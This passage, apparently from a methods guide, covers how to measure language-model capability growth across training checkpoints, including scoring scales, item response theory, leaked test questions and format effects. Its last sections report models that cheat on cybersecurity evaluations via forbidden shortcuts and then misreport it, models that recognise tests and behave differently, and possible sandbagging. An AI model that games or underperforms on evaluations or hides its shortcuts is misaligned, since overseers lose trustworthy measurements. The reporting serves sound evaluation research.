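Fitting a growth model to such suites requires deciding which part of training to include. In the PolyPythias, accuracy rose most after step 1,000, then fell between steps 10,000 and 100,000 at every size except the largest, so one straight line would average the rise and the fall. The differences between runs may not grow steadily either. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the probabilities that differently seeded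 models assign to the next token. The models' predictions first became more alike, then diverged sharply, and later slowly became more alike again, though the smaller models never completed this last phase. If scores follow the same pattern, a run that gains quickly in one phase may gain slowly in the next, and the slope variance will depend on the phase. Combining the five PolyPythias sizes would provide 50 runs and a much better estimate of that variance, but only over a phase in which the slopes vary by about the same amount at every size.

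## What scale growth is measured on

Comparing slopes across runs requires assuming that a one-point gain represents the same improvement in each run. Suppose one run's accuracy rises from 50% to 60% while another's rises from 90% to 95%. The first run gained twice as many points, but it eliminated only a fifth of its errors, while the second eliminated half.

A third way to compare them is by log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds of a correct answer. The odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong.

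| Measure of growth | 50% to 60% | 90% to 95% |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | 10 | 5 |
| Share of errors eliminated | 20% | 50% |
| Log-odds | 0.41 | 0.75 |

Education researchers call the second measure Hake's gain. *Interpreting gains and losses in conceptual test using Item Response Theory* (2015) warns that neither this measure nor the raw gain is an interval scale, one on which equal differences represent equal amounts of progress.

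The choice of scale matters little in the middle of the range. The invented run climbs from 40% to 55% over 50 intervals, and its log-odds rise by about 0.30 in each half, so growth looks steady on either scale. If the same run climbed from 80% to 95%, its log-odds would rise by 0.56 in the first half and 1.00 in the second, so growth that is steady in percentage points would speed up in log-odds.

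### Floors and ceilings

On a four-option test, a model that picks answers at random scores about 25%. If it can answer 4% of the questions and guesses the rest, it scores about 28%, so early gains are easily mistaken for noise. Once a model answers every question correctly, the test can't measure further improvement. If 3% of the answer keys are wrong, a perfect model scores only about 97%, and the log-odds of its score level off there as though learning had stopped.

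Changing the scale can't recover differences hidden by a floor or ceiling, because two checkpoints with identical answers get identical scores on every scale. The remedy is to add questions of the right difficulty. Kissane, in *The Measurement of Change as the Study of the Rate of Change*, recommends linking easier and harder tests with a statistical model of question difficulty to create one scale with a wider range.

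### Sudden jumps

All-or-nothing scoring can distort a growth curve even when the score is far from the ceiling. If a correct answer consists of ten tokens and the model gets each one right independently with the same probability, the chance of a fully correct answer is that probability to the tenth power.

| Chance of getting each token right | Chance of a fully correct answer |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
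| 60% | 0.6% |
| 70% | 2.8% |
| 80% | 10.7% |
| 90% | 34.9% |
| 100% | 100% |

Per-token accuracy rises in equal increments, while the score stays near zero for the first half of the series and then rises sharply. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) describes the same effect for answers that require several correct steps.

This effect was central to a dispute over "emergent abilities". According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), Jason Wei and colleagues used the term in 2022 for skills that are absent in smaller models and appear suddenly beyond some size or amount of computing. *Emergence* (2025) reports that they listed 137 such abilities. In 2023, Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied that the jumps came from the researchers' choice of metric, and that continuous measures of the same outputs improved smoothly and predictably.

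Later work supports part of the reply. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) cites the DataDecide result that continuous measures make five benchmarks over 80% predictable with 0.01% of the target compute. But *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, concludes that metric choice explains only some of the reported sharp transitions, since researchers have also seen them in continuous measures within single training runs.

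*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) found sharp rises during training even in the probability of the correct token, which is a continuous measure. These rises could still be an effect of the scale, because probability is bounded between 0 and 1, so steady growth in log-odds produces an S-shaped curve that can look abrupt. The paper's stronger evidence is that changing a few parts of the model's attention mechanism brought out capabilities before they arose naturally.

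*A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* (2026) uses an unbounded measure, the difference in log-likelihood between a grammatical sentence and an ungrammatical one. For most grammatical phenomena, this difference rose over the same stretch of training as accuracy. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) reports scores that swing back and forth between checkpoints, both in accuracy and in the probability of the correct answer minus that of the incorrect one. Rescaling a curve can make a gentle rise look steep, but it can't turn a rise into a fall, so the choice of metric is less likely to explain swings than jumps.

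A smooth average loss curve can also hide sudden improvements. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025) found such improvements in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* by splitting the loss into parts for groups of similar examples. A jump from one model size to the next may also be due to chance. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), models that differed only in their random seed fell into a high-scoring and a low-scoring group on an addition task. With one model per size, scores could therefore seem to jump only because a smaller model fell into the low-scoring group and the next size up fell into the high-scoring one.

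Replacing accuracy with the probability of the right answer also changes what the probe measures. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, point out that multiple-choice accuracy also depends on the probabilities the model gives the wrong options. If the probability of the right option rises from 0.30 to 0.35 while that of one wrong option rises from 0.25 to 0.40, the measured probability improves, but the model's answer changes from right to wrong.

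### Item response theory

Accuracy counts every question equally, whether it is easy or hard. Item response theory instead models the chance that a particular model answers a particular question correctly. In the two-parameter version,

chance of a correct answer = 1 / [1 + e^(−a × (θ − b))]

Here θ (theta) is the model's latent ability, b is the question's difficulty and a is its discrimination, which determines how steeply the chance of a correct answer rises with ability. Ability and difficulty share a scale, and a model whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering it correctly. Under this formula, the log-odds of a correct answer are a × (θ − b), so latent ability is measured on a log-odds scale that takes the questions' properties into account.

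The simpler Rasch model gives every question the same discrimination. Moses (2025), in *Scaling, Equating, and Linking*, explains that the number of correct answers then contains all the information about ability. If every checkpoint answers the same questions, moving from accuracy to a Rasch scale changes the spacing between checkpoints but not their order. The two-parameter model weights each correct answer by the question's discrimination, so a checkpoint with fewer correct answers can receive a higher ability estimate. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026), discriminations varied about tenfold within each of eight benchmarks. A three-parameter model adds a floor for guessing, which *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) describes as the chance that a minimally capable model answers correctly.

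A question reveals most about a model when its difficulty matches the model's ability. A far stronger model will get it right, and would still get it right if it improved, so the answer says little about the improvement. Fisher information expresses this as a number. It is the square of the slope of the chance curve divided by the variance of the answer:

information = a² × P × (1 − P)

where P is the chance of a correct answer.

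| Ability minus difficulty | Chance (a = 1) | Information (a = 1) | Chance (a = 2) | Information (a = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.25 | 50% | 1.00 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.20 | 88% | 0.42 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.05 | 99.8% | 0.01 |

The standard error of an ability estimate is roughly 1 divided by the square root of the total information. Fifty questions with a discrimination of 1 and difficulty matched to the model's ability give a standard error of 0.28. If all 50 are three units too easy, the standard error rises to 0.67. Higher discrimination helps only when difficulty is close to ability, and at three units away it reduces the information a question provides.

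When the questions' parameters are already known, an analyst estimates ability by finding the θ that makes the observed answers most probable. If a checkpoint gets every question right or every question wrong, no finite θ does this. Analysts often add a prior, which is an assumption about how abilities are distributed. Moses notes that one common estimate that uses a prior is too high for weak test takers and too low for strong ones. In a training run that starts below the prior's average and ends above it, this bias would flatten the estimated growth slope, especially with a short probe.

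### Fluid Benchmarking

In *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025) applied these ideas to checkpoints. They took the published answers of 102 finished models on six benchmarks (ARC Challenge, GSM8K, HellaSwag, MMLU, TruthfulQA and WinoGrande, a test of common sense) and fitted a two-parameter model to each benchmark. They left out fine-tuned models and relatives of the models they planned to test.

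They then tested six training runs, with 61 to 94 checkpoints each. Every checkpoint starts a benchmark with the same question. After each answer, the method re-estimates the checkpoint's ability and picks the unused question that gives the most information at that level. Early checkpoints therefore get mostly easy questions, and later ones get harder questions.

Hofmann and colleagues used three measures in their comparison. Validity was the distance between a model's rank on one benchmark and its rank by accuracy on another that tests a similar capability. Total variation was the sum of the absolute score changes between consecutive checkpoints, divided by the net change over the run. Monotonicity was the absolute value of the rank correlation between checkpoint order and score. Lower values are better for validity and total variation, and higher values are better for monotonicity.

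| Questions per benchmark | Method | Rank distance | Total variation | Monotonicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Random questions, accuracy | 20.0 | 29.0 | 0.47 |
| 10 | Random questions, latent ability | 14.1 | 18.2 | 0.48 |
| 10 | Fluid Benchmarking | 10.1 | 10.7 | 0.76 |
| 100 | Random questions, accuracy | 16.9 | 19.8 | 0.64 |
| 100 | Random questions, latent ability | 10.6 | 17.8 | 0.71 |
| 100 | Fluid Benchmarking | 8.7 | 6.1 | 0.85 |
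| 500 | Random questions, accuracy | 9.1 | 10.2 | 0.79 |
| 500 | Random questions, latent ability | 8.4 | 10.9 | 0.85 |
| 500 | Fluid Benchmarking | 8.3 | 4.9 | 0.88 |
| All | Accuracy | 9.1 | 23.8 | 0.85 |

The middle rows show the effects of the latent ability scale and adaptive selection separately. With 100 questions, switching from accuracy to latent ability accounted for most of the improvement in rank distance, and adaptive selection accounted for most of the fall in total variation. With 500 random questions, total variation was slightly higher for latent ability than for accuracy.

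Adaptive selection helps partly by avoiding faulty questions, which tend to have low discrimination. Sets of 100 MMLU questions contained an average of 0.75 mislabelled questions when chosen at random and 0.01 when chosen adaptively. The method also delayed the ceiling effect. Over the last 30% of one run, OLMo 2's accuracy on 500 random HellaSwag questions showed no consistent rise, while its estimated ability kept rising.

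The total variation figures need some caution, because accuracy on all the questions varied more than twice as much as accuracy on 500 random ones, even though a longer probe should be less noisy. This is probably because total variation is divided by net change. A curve that ends close to where it began therefore gets a very large value, and a few such curves can dominate the average. Like other smoothness criteria, total variation and monotonicity also penalise a probe for correctly showing a rise followed by a fall.

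### Difficulties from finished models, abilities of early checkpoints

When every checkpoint answers the same questions, most of the item-sampling error cancels when their scores are compared. Under adaptive testing, two checkpoints may share few questions, and their scores are comparable only if the estimated question difficulties are right for both. Hofmann and colleagues estimated those difficulties from finished models, so their method relies on each question having the same difficulty for a model a tenth of the way through training as for a finished one.

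Guessing breaks this assumption because a checkpoint that guesses among four options gets 25% right at any difficulty, while the two-parameter formula predicts a chance of success that falls toward zero as questions get harder. With a discrimination of 1, a score of 25% implies an ability 1.1 units below the difficulty of the questions. The same guesser would therefore get an ability estimate of −1.1 on questions of difficulty 0 and −3.1 on questions of difficulty −2. An adaptive test gives easier questions after wrong answers, so the starting point of the growth curve depends partly on how many easy questions the benchmark has.

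The relative difficulty of questions varies between models, even fully trained ones. In *Diagnosing Model—Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM*, Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026) analysed 1,348 models on 5,761 questions from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning tasks. Two variants of one model differed by only 17 correct answers overall. Yet on one task, the first did about 30 percentage points better when the correct option was A, and the second about 35 points better when it was C. If a model develops such a preference halfway through training, its estimated ability will shift depending on which questions it is given.

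A latent scale can show improvement when a model is getting worse. The Amber model becomes less truthful during training, and its accuracy on TruthfulQA falls. But when Hofmann and colleagues fitted a single ability scale to all six benchmarks, Amber's estimated ability on TruthfulQA rose, because the statistical model gave most weight to questions that followed the general trend. They therefore kept a separate scale for each benchmark.

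The results offer some indirect support for the assumption, since badly wrong difficulties would probably have made the curves more erratic and the rank predictions worse. A direct test of measurement invariance would estimate the difficulties separately from early and late checkpoints of several runs and compare them. The top of the scale also needs updating for stronger models, because all the questions that no calibration model could answer get the same maximum difficulty.

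### Growth curves for latent ability

Calibrating on checkpoints avoids part of this problem. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Scaling Laws*, used 6,612 checkpoints from the DataDecide suite, which covers 25 mixtures of training text and 14 model sizes up to 1 billion parameters. They estimated the question parameters from five mixtures and tested the other 20 with 50 questions per benchmark. Their preferred version uses the probability a model gives to the correct option instead of right and wrong answers.

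They found that ability rose in a straight line with the logarithm of computing:

ability = slope × log(computing) + constant

Within a run of one model size, ability therefore rises by about the same amount each time the training text doubles. Ability estimated from the easier half of a benchmark also predicted the growth curve on the harder half, with consistently low error. Ability on ARC Easy likewise predicted the curve on ARC Challenge.

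The method failed to predict which text mixtures would do best on BoolQ (a set of yes-or-no questions), HellaSwag and WinoGrande. Truong and colleagues attribute this to questions that are too alike. The standard deviation of difficulty was 0.19 on BoolQ and 0.55 on ARC Challenge. But Hofmann and colleagues got some of their steadiest curves on HellaSwag, so the failure there may be due more to small models, or to the harder task of ranking similar mixtures, than to the benchmark. Truong and colleagues add that difficulties estimated under one test setup may not carry over to another.

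Choi (2026), in *An Anchored Logistic Family for Bounded Trait Measurement and Growth*, proposes a scale with fixed ends, running from 0, where a learner fails every task in a domain, to 1, where the learner succeeds at all of them. A related curve describes growth over time with four parameters: the starting level, the final level, the rate of learning and the timing of the growth.

In Choi's simulations, a program predicts each learner's next level from the past ones and combines the prediction with new answers. If the curve has as many free parameters as there are past measurements, it passes through all of them, leaving zero error, and the program treats its next prediction as almost certain. The typical error was 0.21 on the 0-to-1 scale, while the reported uncertainty was seven times too small. This was worse than ignoring the learner's history. Choi's rule is to keep the number of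 growth parameters at least one below the number of past measurements and never to let the estimated error fall below the known measurement error. A developer who fits a four-parameter curve therefore needs at least five checkpoints, and many more to estimate the slope precisely. The curve can't represent a rise followed by a fall, however many checkpoints there are.

Choi looked three times for evidence that the bounded scale measures ability better than ordinary item response theory and found none. Although the scale's ends seem fixed, they depend on the calibration group. Changing that group moved the same test taker's estimate by 69% of the spread in scores, whereas replacing the tasks with an easier or harder half moved estimates by at most 1.5%. Ordinary latent scales also depend on the calibration group, because their unit is usually that group's standard deviation. A slope of 0.1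 per interval may therefore become 0.08 when a developer recalibrates with a more varied set of models, even though the run is the same.

### The argument over equal intervals

Recalibrating in this way multiplies every slope by the same number, so it does not affect comparisons between runs. The deeper dispute is whether a one-unit gain means the same at the bottom of the scale as at the top. Ballou (2009), in *Test Scaling and Value-Added Measurement*, found that some psychometricians treat latent ability as an interval scale, some treat it as only an ordering, and others think the question has no answer.

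The main objection is that an analyst can stretch the ability scale unevenly, adjust the questions' curves to match, and get a model that fits the answers exactly as well as the original. The data then give no reason to prefer either scale.

Ballou replies that the data can contain more than a ranking. Suppose checkpoint B does as well on a hard question as checkpoint A does on an easy one, and checkpoint D does as well on the hard question as checkpoint C does on the easy one. The steps from A to B and from C to D are then equal in the sense that each makes up for the same increase in difficulty. If every other pair of questions leads to the same conclusion, ability has equal intervals, and stretching the scale unevenly would destroy this pattern. Measurement theorists call this structure additive conjoint measurement.

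The Rasch model has this structure. In the two-parameter model, the curves of two questions can cross, so that one question is harder for weak models and the other is harder for strong ones. Moses considers equal intervals harder to defend in that case. Ballou argues that an extended version of the theory covers this case, but doubts that real test data meet the conditions exactly.

More than one scale can meet the requirements for an interval scale. Ballou imagines a factory where output depends on the share of time a worker pays attention and the share of time the machine runs. A measurement theorist who sees only the output derives one interval scale of productivity, and an engineer with a stopwatch derives another. The theorist's scale is the logarithm of the engineer's. A worker whose attention rises from 20% to 40%, and then to 60%, makes two equal gains on the engineer's scale, but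 gains of 0.69 and 0.41 on the theorist's. Both scales are legitimate, but they measure different properties.

The publisher of the Comprehensive Test of Basic Skills, a school test, first used item response theory in 1981. On the resulting scale, average reading scores rose by 91 points between first and second grade and by 5 between eleventh and twelfth. In mathematical computation, the gains were 186 and 0. Pupils may learn that much less in later years, or the scale may compress growth at the top. On such a scale, raising the chance of success from 10% to 90% takes the same gain in ability for a hard question as for an easy one, so growth at the top is compressed if hard material takes more learning to master. Both explanations are also possible when a model's measured ability grows more slowly towards the end of training.

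Researchers can test whether a scale has equal intervals, though Domingue (2014), in *Evaluating the Equal-Interval Hypothesis with Test Score Scales*, notes that errors in the answers make the required conditions hard to verify. Developers have an advantage because a saved checkpoint, unlike a pupil, can answer the same question hundreds of times, which gives a precise success rate for each checkpoint on each question.

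### If only the order is meaningful

Some conclusions depend only on the order of the scores, so they hold on any scale that preserves that order. Examples are that a run has improved, that one run is ahead of another at a given checkpoint, or that a score rose and then fell. Kendall's tau also uses only the order. Accuracy, log-odds and Rasch ability put scores on the same questions in the same order, but the two-parameter model can order them differently.

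Statements about the shape or size of growth depend on the scale. For example, growth can be slowing in percentage points but not in log-odds. Growth rate reliability and the shrinkage of slopes also depend on the scale, because they are based on averages and variances of slopes. There is no scale-independent answer to whether a run that went from 50% to 60% grew faster than one that went from 90% to 95%.

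Runs that pass through the same levels are easier to compare, because the developer can measure how much training text each takes to get from one level to another, and text has a natural unit. If one run takes 100 billion tokens to get from 50% to 60% and another takes 150 billion on the same questions, the first grew faster over that range on any scale that keeps the scores in the same order. It is better to read the crossing points from a fitted trend than from individual scores, since noise makes the first score above a level come too early. In the invented run, that score will come at least four intervals before the trend reaches the level more than half the time.

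## Whether a rising score shows a rising capability

A run whose score climbs from 40% to 55% has improved on the probe, whichever scale the developer prefers. Concluding that the capability behind the probe has grown takes an argument with four premises:

1. The score rose between two checkpoints.
2. The rise is larger than noise would explain.
3. The probe relates to the capability in the same way at both checkpoints.
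4. Nothing else moved the score.

Slopes and standard errors are evidence for only the first two premises. Suppose the training text of the invented run contains answers to some of the probe's 500 questions, spread evenly through the run. In each interval the model memorises the answer to one question it would otherwise have got wrong, which adds 0.2 points to its score. If improved skill adds only 0.1 points, the score still rises by 0.3. The slope of a line fitted through 20 checkpoints has the same standard error as before, 0.058, so it is about five standard errors above zero, although two thirds of it comes from memorised answers.

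Using more checkpoints would only measure this mixture more precisely. Growth rate reliability could even rise, because runs whose training data happened to include more of the answers would have steeper slopes, and the coefficient treats any lasting difference in slope as a true difference.

The third premise fails when the model has memorised the answers, because those questions no longer measure the skill. The fourth fails when the questions still measure the skill but something outside them, such as a better prompt, raises the score. Some faults fit under either premise.

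### Measurement invariance over time

A probe has measurement invariance over time if two checkpoints with the same capability have the same chance of answering each question correctly, whenever in the run the developer saved them:

P(correct | capability, time) = P(correct | capability)

Psychologists who follow people over months or years test this condition with a series of statistical models. Each question gets its own line at each time:

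score on the question = intercept + loading × ability + error

A question's loading is how much its score changes with ability, and its intercept is the score expected at a fixed reference level of ability. The researcher first fits a model in which the same questions reflect the same ability on every occasion, while loadings and intercepts may change. A second model keeps each question's loading constant over time, a third also keeps the intercepts constant, and the strictest also keeps the error variances constant. If the fit becomes clearly worse at one step, the condition added there probably doesn't hold. Comparing average ability over time requires constant loadings and intercepts. In item response theory, the equivalents are constant discriminations and difficulties.

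Invariance tests detect only questions that change in difficulty relative to the others. If every question became 0.5 units easier while ability did not change, the answers would look the same as if ability had risen by 0.5 units. Researchers therefore assume that certain questions, called anchors, have not changed. But a model that learns to pick a letter from a list of options may improve on every question in the probe, including the anchors. The developer can then mistake a new test-taking skill for knowledge without the invariance test detecting a problem.

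The tests also need many individuals. If 500 people each answer a question of medium difficulty once per occasion, a researcher has about an 80% chance of detecting a 0.35-unit shift in its difficulty. With ten training runs, the shift would have to be about 2.5 units for the same chance of detection, which is the difference between a 50% and a 92% chance of a correct answer. A single run has no variation across individuals, so researchers can't use it to estimate the loadings in the usual way. Adding a few checkpoints doesn't help much, because a steady rise in ability is hard to distinguish from a question steadily becoming easier for some other reason.

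A developer with one run can instead check the questions one by one. If their difficulties are known from other models, the overall rise in ability predicts the gain on each question. With a rise of 0.3 units and a discrimination of 1, a model that used to answer a question correctly 10% of the time should now do so 13% of the time. If the rate has jumped to 95%, the developer should search the training text for that question. Twenty answers to the question from each checkpoint are enough to show such a jump, but a single switch from wrong to right is not, since Nishida and colleagues found that the answers to many questions switch back and forth during training.

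### Practice effects and leaked questions

People usually do better the second time they take a test because they remember some questions, have worked out a strategy or feel calmer. Psychologists can separate this practice effect from the effect of a treatment by using a comparison group that takes the test equally often. Testing a checkpoint doesn't change it, so later checkpoints can benefit from practice only if the test gets into the training data, for example because someone posted the questions online or a developer reused old test records as training text.

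Human testing has long had similar problems. *Machine Psychometrics* (Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin, 2026) lists coaching, exposure of test items and teaching to the test among them, and argues that a benchmark that becomes a target may end up measuring how familiar models are with its structure.

A developer's choices can also give a model practice for a test. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) reports that the developers of Gemma and Llama 3 chose their mixtures of training text partly by comparing benchmark results. A model developed this way may never train on a test question, but it trains on text selected to raise test scores. Changing the mixture in the middle of a run because scores on one probe are lagging has the same effect on a smaller scale. A developer would therefore be wise to keep at least one probe out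 of such decisions.

Even a small leak of test questions into the training text can raise a growth curve a lot. If a model with 45% accuracy memorises the answers to 25 leaked questions out of 500, its score rises by 2.75 points, as much as it would normally gain in nine intervals. The curve has a step if the questions all arrive in one batch of documents, but if they are scattered through the text it only gets steeper, which is harder to tell from learning.

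A developer who recorded the order of the training documents can look up when each leaked question appeared in training and compare the model's results before and after. If the model goes from wrong to right on 11 of the 25 leaked questions and from right to wrong on one, its average score on them rises by 40 points with a standard error of 11, which is strong evidence of memorisation. The same change raises the score for the whole probe by only 2 points, which chance could easily explain.

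The first step is to look for test items that leaked into the training data. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) compared all 1,535 of its training tasks with 3,251 test items from 12 groups of benchmarks, looking for identical passages, near-duplicates, and tasks that meant the same thing in different words. The comparison used the full text of each task but left out reference answers and scoring criteria. This kind of search covers only the tasks that go into it, so the far larger body of text from a model's earlier training needs a separate search.

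Training tasks can reveal the method a test requires without repeating any of its questions. *GDPevo* (2026), a benchmark of how well AI agents learn from experience with business tasks, has 24 groups of five training tasks and five held-out test tasks. It warns that if the training tasks demonstrate the test procedure, an improvement may come from reusing a template. If they are unrelated to the test, a lack of improvement doesn't show that the agent can't learn. *GDPevo* therefore spreads individual rules across the training tasks and combines them in new ways in the test.

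### Learning the format of a test

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues use the term "training on the test task" for any practice that uses knowledge of the tests during training, such as adding question-and-answer templates to the training text. They show that it can account for much of the apparent progress, though they don't regard it as cheating.

They tested 56 base models, which are models without assistant fine-tuning, with 70 million to 70 billion parameters. They divided the models at November 2023, around the time when technical reports began to mention such practices, and fitted the equation

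accuracy = chance level + α × max(0, log compute − threshold) + θ × newer

where "newer" is 1 for models trained after that date and 0 for the others. The coefficient θ is the newer models' lead at equal compute. It was 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K. The researchers then fine-tuned every model on the same material, which consisted of about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics examples for GSM8K. Afterwards both leads were about half a point and statistically indistinguishable from zero.

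The researchers also produced the effect deliberately. They fine-tuned only the older models and compared them with copies that had not been fine-tuned. The fine-tuned models scored 8.6 points higher on MMLU and 22.3 points higher on GSM8K. Fine-tuning both groups removed these differences.

Another experiment changed the format of the questions. In a multiple-choice test, the prompt includes all the options and the model picks one. In a cloze test, the prompt contains only the question, and the tester checks which option the model gives the highest probability as a continuation. The table gives the newer models' lead in percentage points, with "none" for differences of 1.4 points or less that were not statistically significant.

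| Benchmark | Cloze | Multiple choice | Multiple choice after equal fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | none | 7.3 | none |
| ARC Challenge | none | 12.0 | none |
| HellaSwag | none | 11.4 | none |

The newer models seem better at multiple-choice questions without knowing more of the answers. Leaked questions are a less likely explanation, because a memorised answer should help in the cloze format too.

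The evidence is weaker for mathematics. Fine-tuning on hundreds of thousands of mathematics examples teaches mathematics as well as a format, so giving older and newer models the same fine-tuning could have erased a real difference in skill. The models were also not tested in a second format, which could have helped separate skill from familiarity with the format.

The study compares different models, but it suggests how test format can distort the growth curve of a single run. The older models stayed near chance on MMLU up to a training compute of about 10²² operations. After these models were fine-tuned on 64,000 examples, their accuracy began to rise at about a twentieth of that compute. The smaller models had probably acquired some of the knowledge already but couldn't use it in a multiple-choice test. Scoring the models' probabilities instead of their choices did not remove the sharp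 rise, so all-or-nothing marking doesn't explain it.

The opposite error arises when a model learns the format during a run. On a test with four options, suppose a model can express only some of what it knows as a letter and guesses the rest:

score = 25% + 75% × share of answers known × share of known answers it can express

On a four-option multiple-choice test, a model that has learned 40% of the answers and otherwise guesses at random would score 31% if it could express a fifth of the answers it has learned, and 55% if it could express them all. The score would rise by 24 points although the model had learned no new facts. The rise would last, appear in other runs with the same training text, and show up on new questions in the same format.

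Whether this is an error depends on what the developer concludes from it. The rise is valid evidence that the model has become better at multiple-choice exams, but not that it knows more.

### Lowering the learning rate

*EvoLM* showed that checkpoints saved mid-run, before the developer lowers the learning rate, score below their potential. While the rate is high, each batch of text moves the weights a long way, partly in directions that suit only that batch.

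If the high learning rate keeps the invented run 3 points below its potential, and this gap closes evenly over the last ten of 50 intervals, the slope in those intervals doubles to 0.6 points per interval. The later checkpoints answer more questions correctly, so the rise is valid evidence of what they can do, but it is poor evidence of how much the model learned from the last stretch of text because half of the gain comes from the learning rate schedule. A developer who extended the final slope to predict the benefit of more training would expect twice the true growth. Many developers also switch to better text in the same phase, which adds a third possible cause of the rise.

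A developer can remove the effect of the learning-rate schedule by copying a mid-run checkpoint, lowering the copy's learning rate to nearly zero over a short period of extra training, and testing it while the original run continues. Repeating this at several points in the run gives a growth curve in which every model has had the same final learning-rate reduction. Merging recent checkpoints approximates this with less compute.

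### Prompts, tools and shortcuts

Using the same prompt and software for every checkpoint removes one source of error, but they may still affect some checkpoints more than others. Gringras tested a scaffold that divides a task among several calls to a model and combines the results. On the same questions from a benchmark of sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user, the scaffold lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8.

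One likely reason is that the scaffold changed the questions. Gringras examined 150 inputs to the step that divides the task and found markers for answer options in 75 of them, but in at most five of the resulting inputs at any one worker position. Most workers therefore answered an open-ended question, and the options reappeared only when the scaffold combined their answers.

The answer format by itself also affects scores. Scores were 19.6 points higher with open-ended questions than with multiple-choice versions on the sycophancy benchmark and 4.8 points higher on a test of social bias, but 9.2 points lower on MMLU. Gringras scored the two formats by different methods, so these gaps include the effect of the scoring. A developer who changed the format between two checkpoints could shift the score by more than the 3 points the invented run gains in ten intervals.

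When a procedure has to change, the developer can retest the old checkpoints with the new version. But a prompt refined on the latest checkpoint may work poorly on earlier ones, which lowers their scores and makes the curve too steep. Testing every checkpoint with several prompts shows whether the growth depends on one of them. It also helps to report a second curve using each checkpoint's best prompt, chosen on separate questions so that the choice doesn't depend on luck.

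A model with access to tools may also find a way around the task. Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026) describes tests in which the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave five leading models cybersecurity tasks, with 475 runs per model. All five tried forbidden shortcuts, such as looking up answers online or searching the evaluation software for information. More capable models did not cheat more often, and AISI attributes the differences in cheating mainly to how developers trained and aligned the models. A change in training could therefore raise a version's score by making the model more likely to cheat.

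Asking the models whether they used a forbidden shortcut is a weak safeguard, since their answers identified the shortcut and called it wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning also often left out the relevant step. Testers have to inspect the models' actions. They can then count every run with a forbidden shortcut as a failure and see how much of the score increase remains.

### Models that recognise a test

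A finished model may notice that it is being tested and change its behaviour. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* explains that more capable models are better at spotting invented data, inconsistent replies from simulated tools and obstacles that look designed to provoke a reaction. A test that seemed realistic to one generation may look artificial to the next. The same questions then present the model with a different situation, which violates measurement invariance. Checking for this may also get harder, because AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening.

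Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes a study in which Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen at OpenAI compared six models' behavior in a test of whether they respect warnings with their behavior in similar situations in real programming work. In 57.0 to 83.7% of the test cases and 4.6 to 23.5% of the real ones, the models wrote in their reasoning that they were being tested. All six did worse in the test than in real work, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points.

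This is surprising if one expects models to behave better when observed. It may be explained by what the models thought the test was for. When they correctly identified its purpose, they succeeded in 61.3% of attempts, compared with 22.8% when they mistook it for a test of resistance to malicious instructions, which calls for the opposite response.

If these mistaken guesses caused the failures, a new version's score could change even if it treated real warnings the same way. If wrong guesses replaced correct ones, rising from 20% to 40% of attempts, the score would fall by 7.7 points. The cause is uncertain, though, because some test cases may have been both harder and more misleading. The test cases also matched real ones only approximately. The test was still useful for ranking models, since OpenAI notes that those with better test scores tended to behave better in real use.

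Recognising a test could distort a model's capability scores as well as behaviour such as respecting warnings. According to Kumari's summary in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic's 2026 risk report warns that a model could "sandbag", or deliberately underperform, on a test of dangerous capabilities. It might do this because humans instructed it to, or to improve its chances of release. The score could then stay flat while the capability grew.

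Research so far gives no general rule for correcting a score. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites a finding that models that mention being tested often behave more safely, the opposite of the result at OpenAI. Knecht and colleagues, cited in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, found that such statements have little effect on behaviour. The studies used different models and tasks, so all three results may be right.

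Counting a model's statements about tests can also miss part of the effect. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* cites evidence that what models learn about evaluations in training may make them behave more safely even if they never mention a test. Researchers can look inside the model instead. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained a simple classifier on the activations of six open models. In every model, it distinguished test prompts from ordinary ones with an AUROC above 0.7, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

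A model may not act on what such a classifier detects, so changing the activations and observing the behaviour gives stronger evidence. Hua and colleagues, also cited in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, trained a model to act differently when it recognised a test. They then adjusted its activations so that it behaved during a test as it did with real users. If a developer made this adjustment to every checkpoint and scores still rose at the same rate, test recognition would be a less likely explanation for the rise.

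### One correct answer and consistent success

Even a rise that passes all these tests can support the wrong conclusion if the developer is vague about what the model can now do. Pass@k measures how often a model solves a problem at least once in k attempts, which is different from how often it succeeds on every attempt. The table compares the two for four independent attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that all four succeed is p⁴.

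| Success on one attempt | At least one of four | All four |
|---|---|---|
| 50% to 60% | 94% to 97% | 6% to 13% |
| 90% to 98% | 99.99% to nearly 100% | 66% to 92% |

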